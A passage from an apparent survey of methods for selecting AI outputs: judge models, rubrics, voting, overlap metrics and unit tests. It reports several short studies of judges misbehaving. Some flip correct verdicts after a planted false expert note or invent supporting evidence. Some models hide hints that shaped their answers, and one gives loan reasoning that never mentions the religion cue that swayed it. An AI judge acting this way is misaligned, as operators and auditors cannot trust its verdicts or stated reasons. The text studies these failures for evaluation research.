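1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not state a preference.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
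3. The scores are added up, and the total decides the ranking.

They compared this with a judge that gave its verdict directly and with one that considered the four criteria before deciding but did not have to fix its evidence. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 pairs, given as wins for summary 1, wins for summary 2, and ties:

| Method | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
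| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Criteria first | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Evidence locked first | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

With locked evidence, the verdicts barely changed. The other four judges showed the same pattern, with ties on 82 to 92 percent of pairs. Ties alone don't explain this stability, because the criteria-first judge also tied most pairs without labels, and most of those ties disappeared when it saw the labels.

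People also considered nearly all of these pairs equal, so the experiment can't show whether the method still picks the better summary when there is one, which is the main question for best-of-N selection. Zhao, Wang and Chen show how a remedy for bias can fail at this. They wrote pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning, and two people agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of 100 pairs. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from choosing the worse answers, but turned many correct choices into ties. The same judges still picked right answers over wrong ones at least 93 percent of the time, so a test with only obvious differences would not have revealed this problem.

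Their solution removes the cue before the comparison. One call rewrites both answers as plain records of their conclusions, support and omissions, and a second call compares the records without the citations. With this method, the better answer won again in 96.5 to 100 percent of cases. By contrast, the published prompt for Proof-Before-Preference shows the labels next to the summaries and relies on an instruction to the judge to score from its notes. A stricter version would give only the notes to a fresh copy of the judge.

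That version would also leave a better record for auditors, who could check that each quotation exists, recompute the total, and edit a note to see whether the score changes. They would still not know why one note earned a 4 rather than a 5, or why the judge left out other evidence.

### Whether longer reasoning leaves a better trail

Some judges now investigate before they decide, and their logs record every step. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four such judges, which could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion from the judge. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. Depending on the judge and the task,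 the note overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts.

In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent because the expert had supposedly found a problem. In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the log likewise showed the correct conclusion before the wrong verdict. An auditor could have found this contradiction by reading the whole log, though a one-line rationale could have hidden it.

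The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented evidence or stopped looking once they found something that supported the note. A log of either behavior may look entirely consistent. Three language models sorted the reversals into these categories, including Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges under study. They could see the correct answer and the judge's log from a run without the note. An auditor of a live system would have neither unless they reran the case.

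The Claude judges' verdicts flipped slightly more often in cases where they took more steps, though this may only mean that difficult cases both take longer and leave more room for doubt. Requiring Sonnet 4.6 to cite something it had observed for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only from 18 to 16 percent. A single line telling it not to defer to earlier reviews reduced them to 5 percent, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30 to 12 percent. The small effect of citations is a reason to doubt that the results for locked evidence, which come from much smaller models, would hold for stronger ones.

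A reasoning trace can also be misleading even if it contains no contradiction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications that differed in the applicant's religion. The model never cited religion in its reasoning. For one version, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and for the other it found that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each trace is reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

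The study automates such comparisons. A language model proposes factors that might matter, and the system varies each one while holding the rest of the input fixed. It then selects the factors that change decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning. This approach partly solves a problem with all the cue experiments, which can only detect influences that somebody thought to test.

Saving the original trace seems better than asking the judge for its reasons later. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to omit an expected item from a list, then asked why the item was missing. They sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the hint, invented another reason or avoided the question. As the title indicates, the hints changed the answers, but the models tended not to disclose them when asked.

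### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, are a record that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of bias in the activations of three open judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each judge the same answer with and without a cue, such as a note that 87 percent of reviewers found it unhelpful, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Over many answers, the differences for one type of cue pointed in a similar direction, v.

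To test whether this direction affected scores, they changed the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + α·v

and let the model finish. With a positive α, answers without any cue received the lower scores that the cue would have caused. With a negative α, answers that did carry the cue got back to roughly their original scores. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Marioriyad and colleagues could only observe that a label changed the verdict, whereas this experiment identifies something inside the model that can produce the change.

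The direction can also be used to flag judgements that a cue may affect. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor to recognise, from the activations, when a cue would lower a score by at least one point out of ten. On three sets of questions not used in training, it ranked a random affected case above a random unaffected one 82 percent of the time. A language model that read only the text did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

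This still falls far short of a list of reasons. The result shows that pushing the activations in this direction is enough to bias a score, but Xu and colleagues don't claim that biased scores normally arise this way. The directions also come from seven types of cue that the researchers chose in advance. The baker's operator could learn from a warning that the score for C probably reflects a claim about its popularity, but not why C would otherwise beat A. And an operator who rents a judge through an API usually can't see its activations.

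## Tests of judges that follow written criteria

An operator who can't learn why a judge preferred C to A can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines such a list, called a rubric, as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. The judge answers the questions one by one, and ordinary software adds up the points. A rubric falls between a judge's overall verdict and an explicit metric because anyone can read the criteria, but a model still decides whether an answer meets them, unless someone can turn the criteria into code.

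### One answer, four criteria

Suppose the baker's operator has a judge score answer C like this:

| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names too short a rise as the likely cause | 5 | met | 5 |
| Explains how to check the dough next time | 3 | met | 3 |
| Uses no more than 150 words | 2 | met | 2 |
| Gives a wrong oven temperature | −4 | not met | 0 |

C gets 10 points. A meets the first two criteria but runs to 170 words, so it gets 8, and the baker receives C.

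When the baker complains, an auditor can redo the addition, count the words and find the sentence that names the short rise. The auditor can also look up the right oven temperature and find that the fourth verdict is wrong. Correcting it brings C down to 6 points, so A should have won. If the judge had given only a single score of 5 out of 5, the auditor would have had no separate verdicts to check.

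The auditor still can't tell why the judge got the temperature wrong. The judge may have missed the sentence, not known the right figure, or misinterpreted the negative points. The grading prompt in *Grad2Reward* (2026) guards against that last mistake by telling the judge to report whether an answer meets the criterion, even when meeting it is bad. The second verdict is harder to settle. If C only tells the baker to watch the dough more closely, the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as explaining how to check it. Without those three points, C would also have lost.

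People can also dispute the weights and the choice of criteria, but both are visible. A professional baker could argue that an answer should lose ten points for a wrong temperature, or that the list should include clarity.

### What written criteria add to an audit

When two people disagree about a total score from a rubric, they can compare verdicts line by line, find the criterion they disagree on, and fix its wording. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed about 6 percent of the criteria in existing rubrics because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, a judge can't definitively check whether a response has the "most up-to-date" information unless the rubric gives a date. A judge that gives overall scores without a rubric may face the same ambiguity, but an expert has no written criterion to correct.

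Verdicts on single criteria can also be very stable. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B judged ten solutions to mathematics problems ten times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3 percent of the time. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria across eight runs. Xie and colleagues' judge agreed with people less often than with itself, on 89.3 percent of 664 criteria.

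When an output has to pass every check, an operator can work out how much each check contributes to rejections. If the checks run in random order and stop at the first failure, each of the k checks that an output fails is equally likely to be the one that rejects it, so each gets 1/k of the responsibility. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proves that this share is the check's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. Adding up the shares over outputs that people have labelled shows which checks catch real flaws and which reject good work.

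A bad rubric can be hard to recognise by inspecting its checks one at a time. If an output must pass all ten checks in a rubric, and each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs independently of the others, the rubric accepts only 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, of correct outputs.

### Reversing the criterion

All this assumes that the judge responds to what a criterion requires. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by turning criteria into their opposites. They used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions. The answers came from two small open models, gemma-7b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct throughout.

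| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Not met both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Met both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The judge almost never accepted both a criterion and its opposite; nearly all its failures were cases in which it rejected both. Bagaria and colleagues report two counts of reversed verdicts without saying which direction each count covers. Under either reading, at least 84 percent of the "met" verdicts on Gemma's answers, and at least 69 percent of those on Llama's, became "not met" when the criterion was reversed.

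A judge can be correct to reject both a criterion and its reversal. For example, if the criterion is that the answer advises seeing a doctor today and the reversal is that it advises waiting, an answer that gives neither piece of advice fails both. If Mistral-7B often wrote reversals of this kind, the low reversal rates overstate the judge's errors. However, a judge that tends to output "not met" regardless of the answer would also reject both.

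A companion experiment avoids most of this difficulty. The criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer intended to meet it and another intended to violate it. The judge classified both answers correctly in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8 percent. It was right about 60 percent of individual answers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the judge clearly performed poorly.

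Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. On held-out criteria, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases, was between 80 and 88 percent. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even an accurate judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, which weakens this evidence against the judge.

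### Whether stronger judges do better

The same Qwen model also did badly in *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests verdicts on single criteria. Its balanced accuracy on the easier cases was 65 percent, while the larger Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b reached about 90. On the harder cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 56 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro got 83 and OpenAI's o3 got 85. o3's score is probably inflated, because o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the labels for those cases.

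Peng and colleagues instead tested judges against human labels, using 2,458 cases from research reports and coding sessions. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, while people scored 94.5 percent against the final labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6 percent, barely better than chance. Coding sessions were harder, and the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for people. The sessions were about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for one criterion could be scattered across many steps.

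The remaining errors can be basic. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, the criterion was that an assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a password-like key but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, though that was a different requirement.

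None of these tests reverses a criterion. Among tests of newer judges, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) comes closest. It had judges decide whether an AI agent had broken a safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost all the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The judges were low-cost models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so responding to a changed standard doesn't seem to require a top model.

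Rewording the policy also changed the low-cost judges' verdicts, even though three annotators confirmed that its meaning stayed the same. It changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was run again. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions to the front changed the most verdicts. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after rewording than when the same prompt was run again.

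### Who writes the criteria

A strong judge can still choose badly if it follows a poor rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested this with 72 security reports on invented cloud systems, 24 of them correct and 48 with one planted flaw. Each of three Claude judges passed 96 to 100 percent of the correct reports when using six checks that a researcher had written for each system, but 0 to 4 percent when using twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the wrongful rejections came from checks for things the task had not requested, such as advice on fixing the problem.

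The researcher wrote the checks knowing which flaws had been planted, an advantage an operator wouldn't have. But when Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a verdict without a rubric, it passed every report that had missed a finding, because the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness.

It also seems unwise to let a model revise a good rubric. After a model reviewed the hand-written checks for gaps and ambiguity, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent. Across the experiments, these reviews deleted 186 checks. Of those, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had helped reject a correct output.

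*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how rubrics affect a judge's choice between two answers. It used 1,147 difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. The judges chose with no rubric, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one.

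| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of these judges did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the pairs were chosen to mislead. All seven judges in the comparison were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly when it used 32 generated rubrics instead of four. Using eight human criteria instead of two raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75 to 85 percent.

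One request was for Java code to translate every possible SQL query into the language of another database. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case was unrealistic. The generated rubric required particular programming tools and complete coverage, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that admitted its limits.

Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method generated did not match any human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable, since this comparison treats the human list as complete. A bad rubric can still be worse than none, as in a test cited by Chen and colleagues where naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6 to 42.9 percent.

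Judges also sometimes ignored good criteria. In one RubricBench case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Having software add up the points, as in the baker's example, prevents this mistake as long as the points reflect which criteria are essential.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a verdict is confirmed when a second judge reads the same criterion and agrees. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-cost language model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges assessed 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from nine test sets, which were drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

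Decision models write no reasoning, but they compared well with language model judges in accuracy. In 27 comparisons, one for each language model judge on each test set, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. Judging everything with Jev cost about six cents, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

Rao and Callison-Burch had reasoned that such different designs should make different mistakes. To check, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven test sets with graded scales. The language model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5 and about 48 percent.

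These shared errors limit what an operator can gain by sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model. The combination can beat the language model only when the decision model keeps a verdict that it got right and the language model would have got wrong. Such cases were rare with Jev. With low-cost language models as the second judge, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. In Subramanian's trials, the combination likewise cost less but had similar accuracy. Stronger second judges gave similar results.

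On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. For essays by learners of English, people put 36 percent of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4 percent there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit the Decider's results, which matched the essay labels about as often as human raters matched each other.

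Some human labels are therefore needed even when the judges agree and the criteria look complete.

### Fixing the rubric and checking the citations

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use human scores for this purpose in a system called RULERS, which also makes the judge's work easier to check. It has three stages:

1. A language model turns a human rubric into a fixed checklist with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. Software stores it with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, so an auditor can confirm that every output faced the same version.
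2. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2, for absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, software checks that the citation follows the rules. The marks are then combined for each quality, so marks of 2, 1 and 2 give five sixths of the maximum.
3. A statistical model fitted to 200 texts that people have scored converts the results to the human scale.

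Hong and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with people using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. They tried four judges on four datasets, and RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were Llama judges scoring summaries. On student essays, GPT-4o reached 0.71 with RULERS, 0.49 with the best alternative method, and 0.44 when asked directly for a score.

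That comparison favors RULERS, because the other methods had no access to the 200 human scores. In a fairer test with GPT-4o-mini, Hong and colleagues applied the same conversion to the other methods. Direct scoring of essays improved from 0.46 to 0.54, still far below RULERS at 0.71. On summaries, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 0.40 for RULERS and 0.39 for another checklist method.

The evidence requirement contributed little to these results. Without it, agreement on essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68, which is within the margin of error. The requirement mainly helps the auditor, as does the locked evidence that Tapwal and colleagues proposed.

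The third stage makes the final score depend on squares and products of the scores for each quality, which makes it harder to trace. The formula is explicit, so an auditor can still rerun it. The last step matches the scores to the human distribution and rounds them. Rounding can create ties, so an operator choosing among several answers should probably rank them before that step. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores but did not measure how often RULERS would pick the best of several answers to one request.

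Locking a rubric also preserves its faults. If an operator locked the twelve security checks that Opus wrote, RULERS would apply their unnecessary requirements to every report.

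## Selection by explicit rules: votes, overlap scores, tests and proof checks

Even with a locked rubric, a language model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Other selection methods replace the model's judgment with software that counts final answers, compares wording, runs tests or checks a proof. Anyone can read the rule the software follows.

### The case for a rule that people can read

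A written rule can meet all four of an auditor's demands, because anyone can reproduce its verdicts, trace them, predict new ones and correct the rule. With a language model judge, the auditor has to rely on an explanation that may be wrong.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of opaque models in areas such as bail and medicine. An explanation can't be completely faithful, Rudin argues, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. Even an explanation that predicts the model's decisions well may give the wrong reasons. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race could roughly predict the decisions of a model that uses age and criminal history but not race.

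The first part of this argument is weaker for a judge's rationale, because a rationale covers only one verdict. "C lost because its temperature was wrong" can be true without reproducing the whole model. But an auditor can't tell whether it is true from the sentence alone, as the experiments with false dates and author labels showed.

Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. An answer about bread has no such columns, so someone first has to decide what to count. Rudin also proposes that organisations introducing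 an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would still suit judges well, because the operator of a judge already has the candidates and could easily run a simple rule on them.

Three years earlier, Lipton (2016) had objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves. People also call a model interpretable when it merely comes with explanations after the fact, as a judge does. A scoring formula with 5,000 weighted features may be decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand. Even a single weight can be misleading,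 since the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Lipton also warns that people can exploit a known rule. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their credit score, by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Rudin answers this kind of worry by arguing that a rule people can game was probably badly designed. That doesn't help much with text, because every available rule measures something other than quality.

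### Counting final answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. It needs no judge or reference answer, but the final answers have to be short enough to match. A vote on the baker's question could show that A and C both blame too short a rise, but it could not choose between them, even though only C gives the wrong oven temperature.

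Matching answers also requires a rule, and a strict rule can treat answers that mean the same thing as different. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) gives the example of "19,000 crore", which fails an exact match with "Rs. 19,000 crore". Pall graded twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. For the model that ranked last under strict matching, a judge accepted 93.9 percent of the answers that the matching rule had rejected. Pall used the rule to grade models, but in a vote it would split the support for a correct answer.

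Voting works because correct answers cluster while errors disperse, according to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026). *Best-of-∞* (2025) collected 85 answers from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to each of 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics contest. On one problem, only 17 of the 85 answers were right, but the errors were so scattered that the right answer was still the most common. On another, 14 answers were right, but the wrong answer 188 was more common. Overall, 74 percent of individual answers were right, while the most common answer was right on 27 of the 30 problems (90 percent).

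As the number of candidates grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and two wrong ones have 30 percent each, a large enough vote is almost always right. If the right answer swaps probabilities with one of the wrong ones, a large vote is almost always wrong, although a single answer would be right 30 percent of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on every problem where the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a particular wrong one more often.

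With weak models, voting can lower accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 answers on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. A lopsided vote was also an unreliable sign of a right answer. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6 percent of the time. Both models are small and old, and a stronger model's most common answer would be wrong less often.

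Votes have held up well against judges on mathematics. *Best-of-∞* compared several ways of choosing among five answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Test | Vote | Judge | Reward model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 88.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH500 (mathematics) | 95.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond (science) | 70.1% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 67.7% |
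| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 76.7% | 72.9% | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 88.8% | 88.1% | 89.4% | 86.0% |

Many of these gaps are within the margins of error, but the vote's lead on MATH500 is not. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and it saw only the last 5,000 characters of each answer's reasoning, so a stronger judge might have beaten the vote. But Zhou and colleagues also found that none of their ten judges reliably beat a vote on two sets of mathematics problems. The judges' few clear wins came when 70-billion-parameter judges chose among weaker models' answers.

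In the largest comparison, the judge did better than the vote. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 81,390 sets of eight candidates from five benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge or reasoning. The judge's first choice was right on 69.0 percent of the sets, and the vote was right on 63.8 percent. In a related test that varied the number of candidates, the judge led by 13.5 points with two candidates, but its lead had disappeared by 14 to 16 candidates. The judge also did 3.2 points worse than the vote on questions that the model usually got right.

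In this trial, the prompt changed from one candidate to the next, unlike in ordinary repeated sampling. Each prompt included an instruction to consider a particular option, which was meant to produce varied reasoning. These instructions probably weakened the vote by pushing candidates towards different answers.

Combining voting with the judge's ranking gave the best results. Ji and colleagues gave each candidate's vote a weight of (k − i)^t, where k is the number of candidates and i is the candidate's place in the judge's ranking, counted here from 0. With t = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and a larger t gives the judge more influence. Suppose the judge ranks two correct candidates above six that share one wrong answer. With t = 1 the correct answer gets 8 + 7 = 15 and loses to the wrong one, which gets 21. With t = 2 the correct answer wins by 113 to 91. Values of t between 2 and 4 gave an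 accuracy of about 70.9 percent.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines votes with a reward model instead. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the candidates, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and returns the answer that wins most often. It beat plain best-of-N selection in 25 of 30 setups. In both methods, an auditor can recount the votes but can't read the reasons for the rankings or scores behind them.

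### Choosing the most typical answer

Minimum Bayes risk selection extends voting to answers that never match exactly. Software compares every candidate with the others and returns the one that is most similar to them on average. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the rule as

y* = argmax over y in Y of (1/N) Σ U(y, y′),

where Y is the set of N candidates, the sum runs over every y′ in Y, and U measures how similar two texts are. If U is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the rule is a majority vote, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out.

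Suppose a model gives the baker three short answers. We can define U for two answers as twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. This is essentially the simplest version of ROUGE.

| Candidate | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 2 | Similarity to 3 | Average with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "the dough rose too briefly" | – | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
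| 2. "the dough rose too long" | 0.80 | – | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3. "the dough needed a long rise" | 0.36 | 0.55 | – | 0.45 |

Candidate 2 wins. (Comparing each candidate with itself, as the full formula does, would not change the order.) Candidates 1 and 3 both mean that the dough had too little time. Candidate 2 contradicts them, but the rule picks it because it shares four words with candidate 1 and the word "long" with candidate 3, so the baker gets the wrong diagnosis. An auditor could find this mistake in a minute, and could also predict that replacing "long" with "lengthy" in candidate 3 would leave candidates 1 and 2 tied.

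Real candidates are longer, and overlap scores work better on them than this example suggests. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used each of five Llama models to generate 30 answers to each of 805 varied requests. GPT-4o then compared the selected answers with answers from GPT-4. The table shows how each method changed the length-corrected win rate relative to greedy decoding.

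| Selection method | Average change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Longest answer | −3.5 points |
| Most typical by an embedding model | −1.4 |
| Most typical by word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 |
| Most typical by BERTScore | +1.5 |
| Highest score from a judge | +1.7 |
| Most typical by the judge's comparisons | +3.6 |

Counting shared words achieved about three quarters of the gain from a judge that scored each answer separately. The judge, Prometheus-2, had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about 2026 judges. The same judge did about twice as well when it scored every answer using each of the others as a reference. That method takes 870 calls for 30 candidates, and the selection no longer follows a rule that people can read.

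Choosing the most typical answer can also mean rejecting an unusually good one. If 29 answers to the baker give the flour as the cause and one correctly gives the short rise, the correct answer will probably be the least typical.

### Metrics that nobody can read

BERTScore and the embedding model are metrics in the sense that they return the same kind of number every time, but both compute it with a neural network. COMET, a widely used translation metric from 2020, goes further by using a network trained on human ratings. The network predicts the quality of a translation from the original sentence, the translation and a reference translation. COMET's developers published the trained network, so anyone can download it and repeat a score.

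Recomputing a COMET score doesn't show why one translation got 0.84 and another 0.81. In Lipton's terms, COMET is neither simulatable nor decomposable. For an auditor, it is much closer to a reward model than to ROUGE's count of shared words, though people call both COMET and ROUGE metrics. An operator who replaces a judge with COMET gets a stable, public scorer but still has no readable rule.

Researchers have to find the weaknesses of such a metric by experiment, as they do with judges. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose translations and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. A scorer with that weakness could easily miss a wrong oven temperature. The embedding model that Wu and colleagues tested had an unintended tendency to select longer answers.

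Selecting outputs by a metric also makes that metric a poor measure of the result, because the winning score overstates quality. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked this against human ratings of translations. The metric used for selection overestimated the quality of the selected translations, and other neural metrics did too, so switching to a second metric for the evaluation did not solve the problem. People rated translations selected with several metrics at once higher than those selected with one.

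Readable rules have the same problem, so an operator who selects by word overlap needs human ratings or another independent check to know how much users have gained.

### Running the code

For code, software can run each candidate program against unit tests, which supply an input and compare the program's output with the correct one. Someone has to write the tests, and the operator needs a safe place to run unknown programs. Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2026. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but misclassifies 2100 as a leap year. An auditor can see from the list of tests that it includes no century year, and can add a test for one in a single line.

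Tests also can't rank the programs that pass. If six of ten candidates pass every test, the operator needs another rule to choose the fastest or the most readable.

The trials by Zhou and colleagues allow an indirect comparison of judges with tests. Judges mostly made programming results worse, and using a larger judge relative to the model that wrote the code made no difference. The trials used tests to decide which programs were correct, so a selector that could run those tests would have found a correct program whenever there was one. The comparison overstates the advantage of tests, because operators rarely have the tests that define success, but it does suggest that those judges were poor at predicting what code would do.

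In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) used code to check answers to mathematics problems. Three open models answered 150 contest questions 16 times each, and the majority vote was right 78.4 percent of the time. At least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7 percent of cases, so a perfect selector could have gained only about nine points over the vote. Each model then wrote eight programs to compute the answer. If at least six programs agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote. This rule corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and replaced no right ones. When only five programs had to agree, it corrected 2.8 and replaced 0.7 right ones. Using eight more written solutions instead of programs, and still requiring six to agree, raised accuracy by only about 0.15 points.

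Running the programs, not just writing them, seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran the programs or asked the model to predict their output. At the same agreement threshold, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions changed no votes. This is weak evidence, because the changes involved only five distinct questions. They also had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the five most common answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and apparently lowered it by 1.1 points on another.

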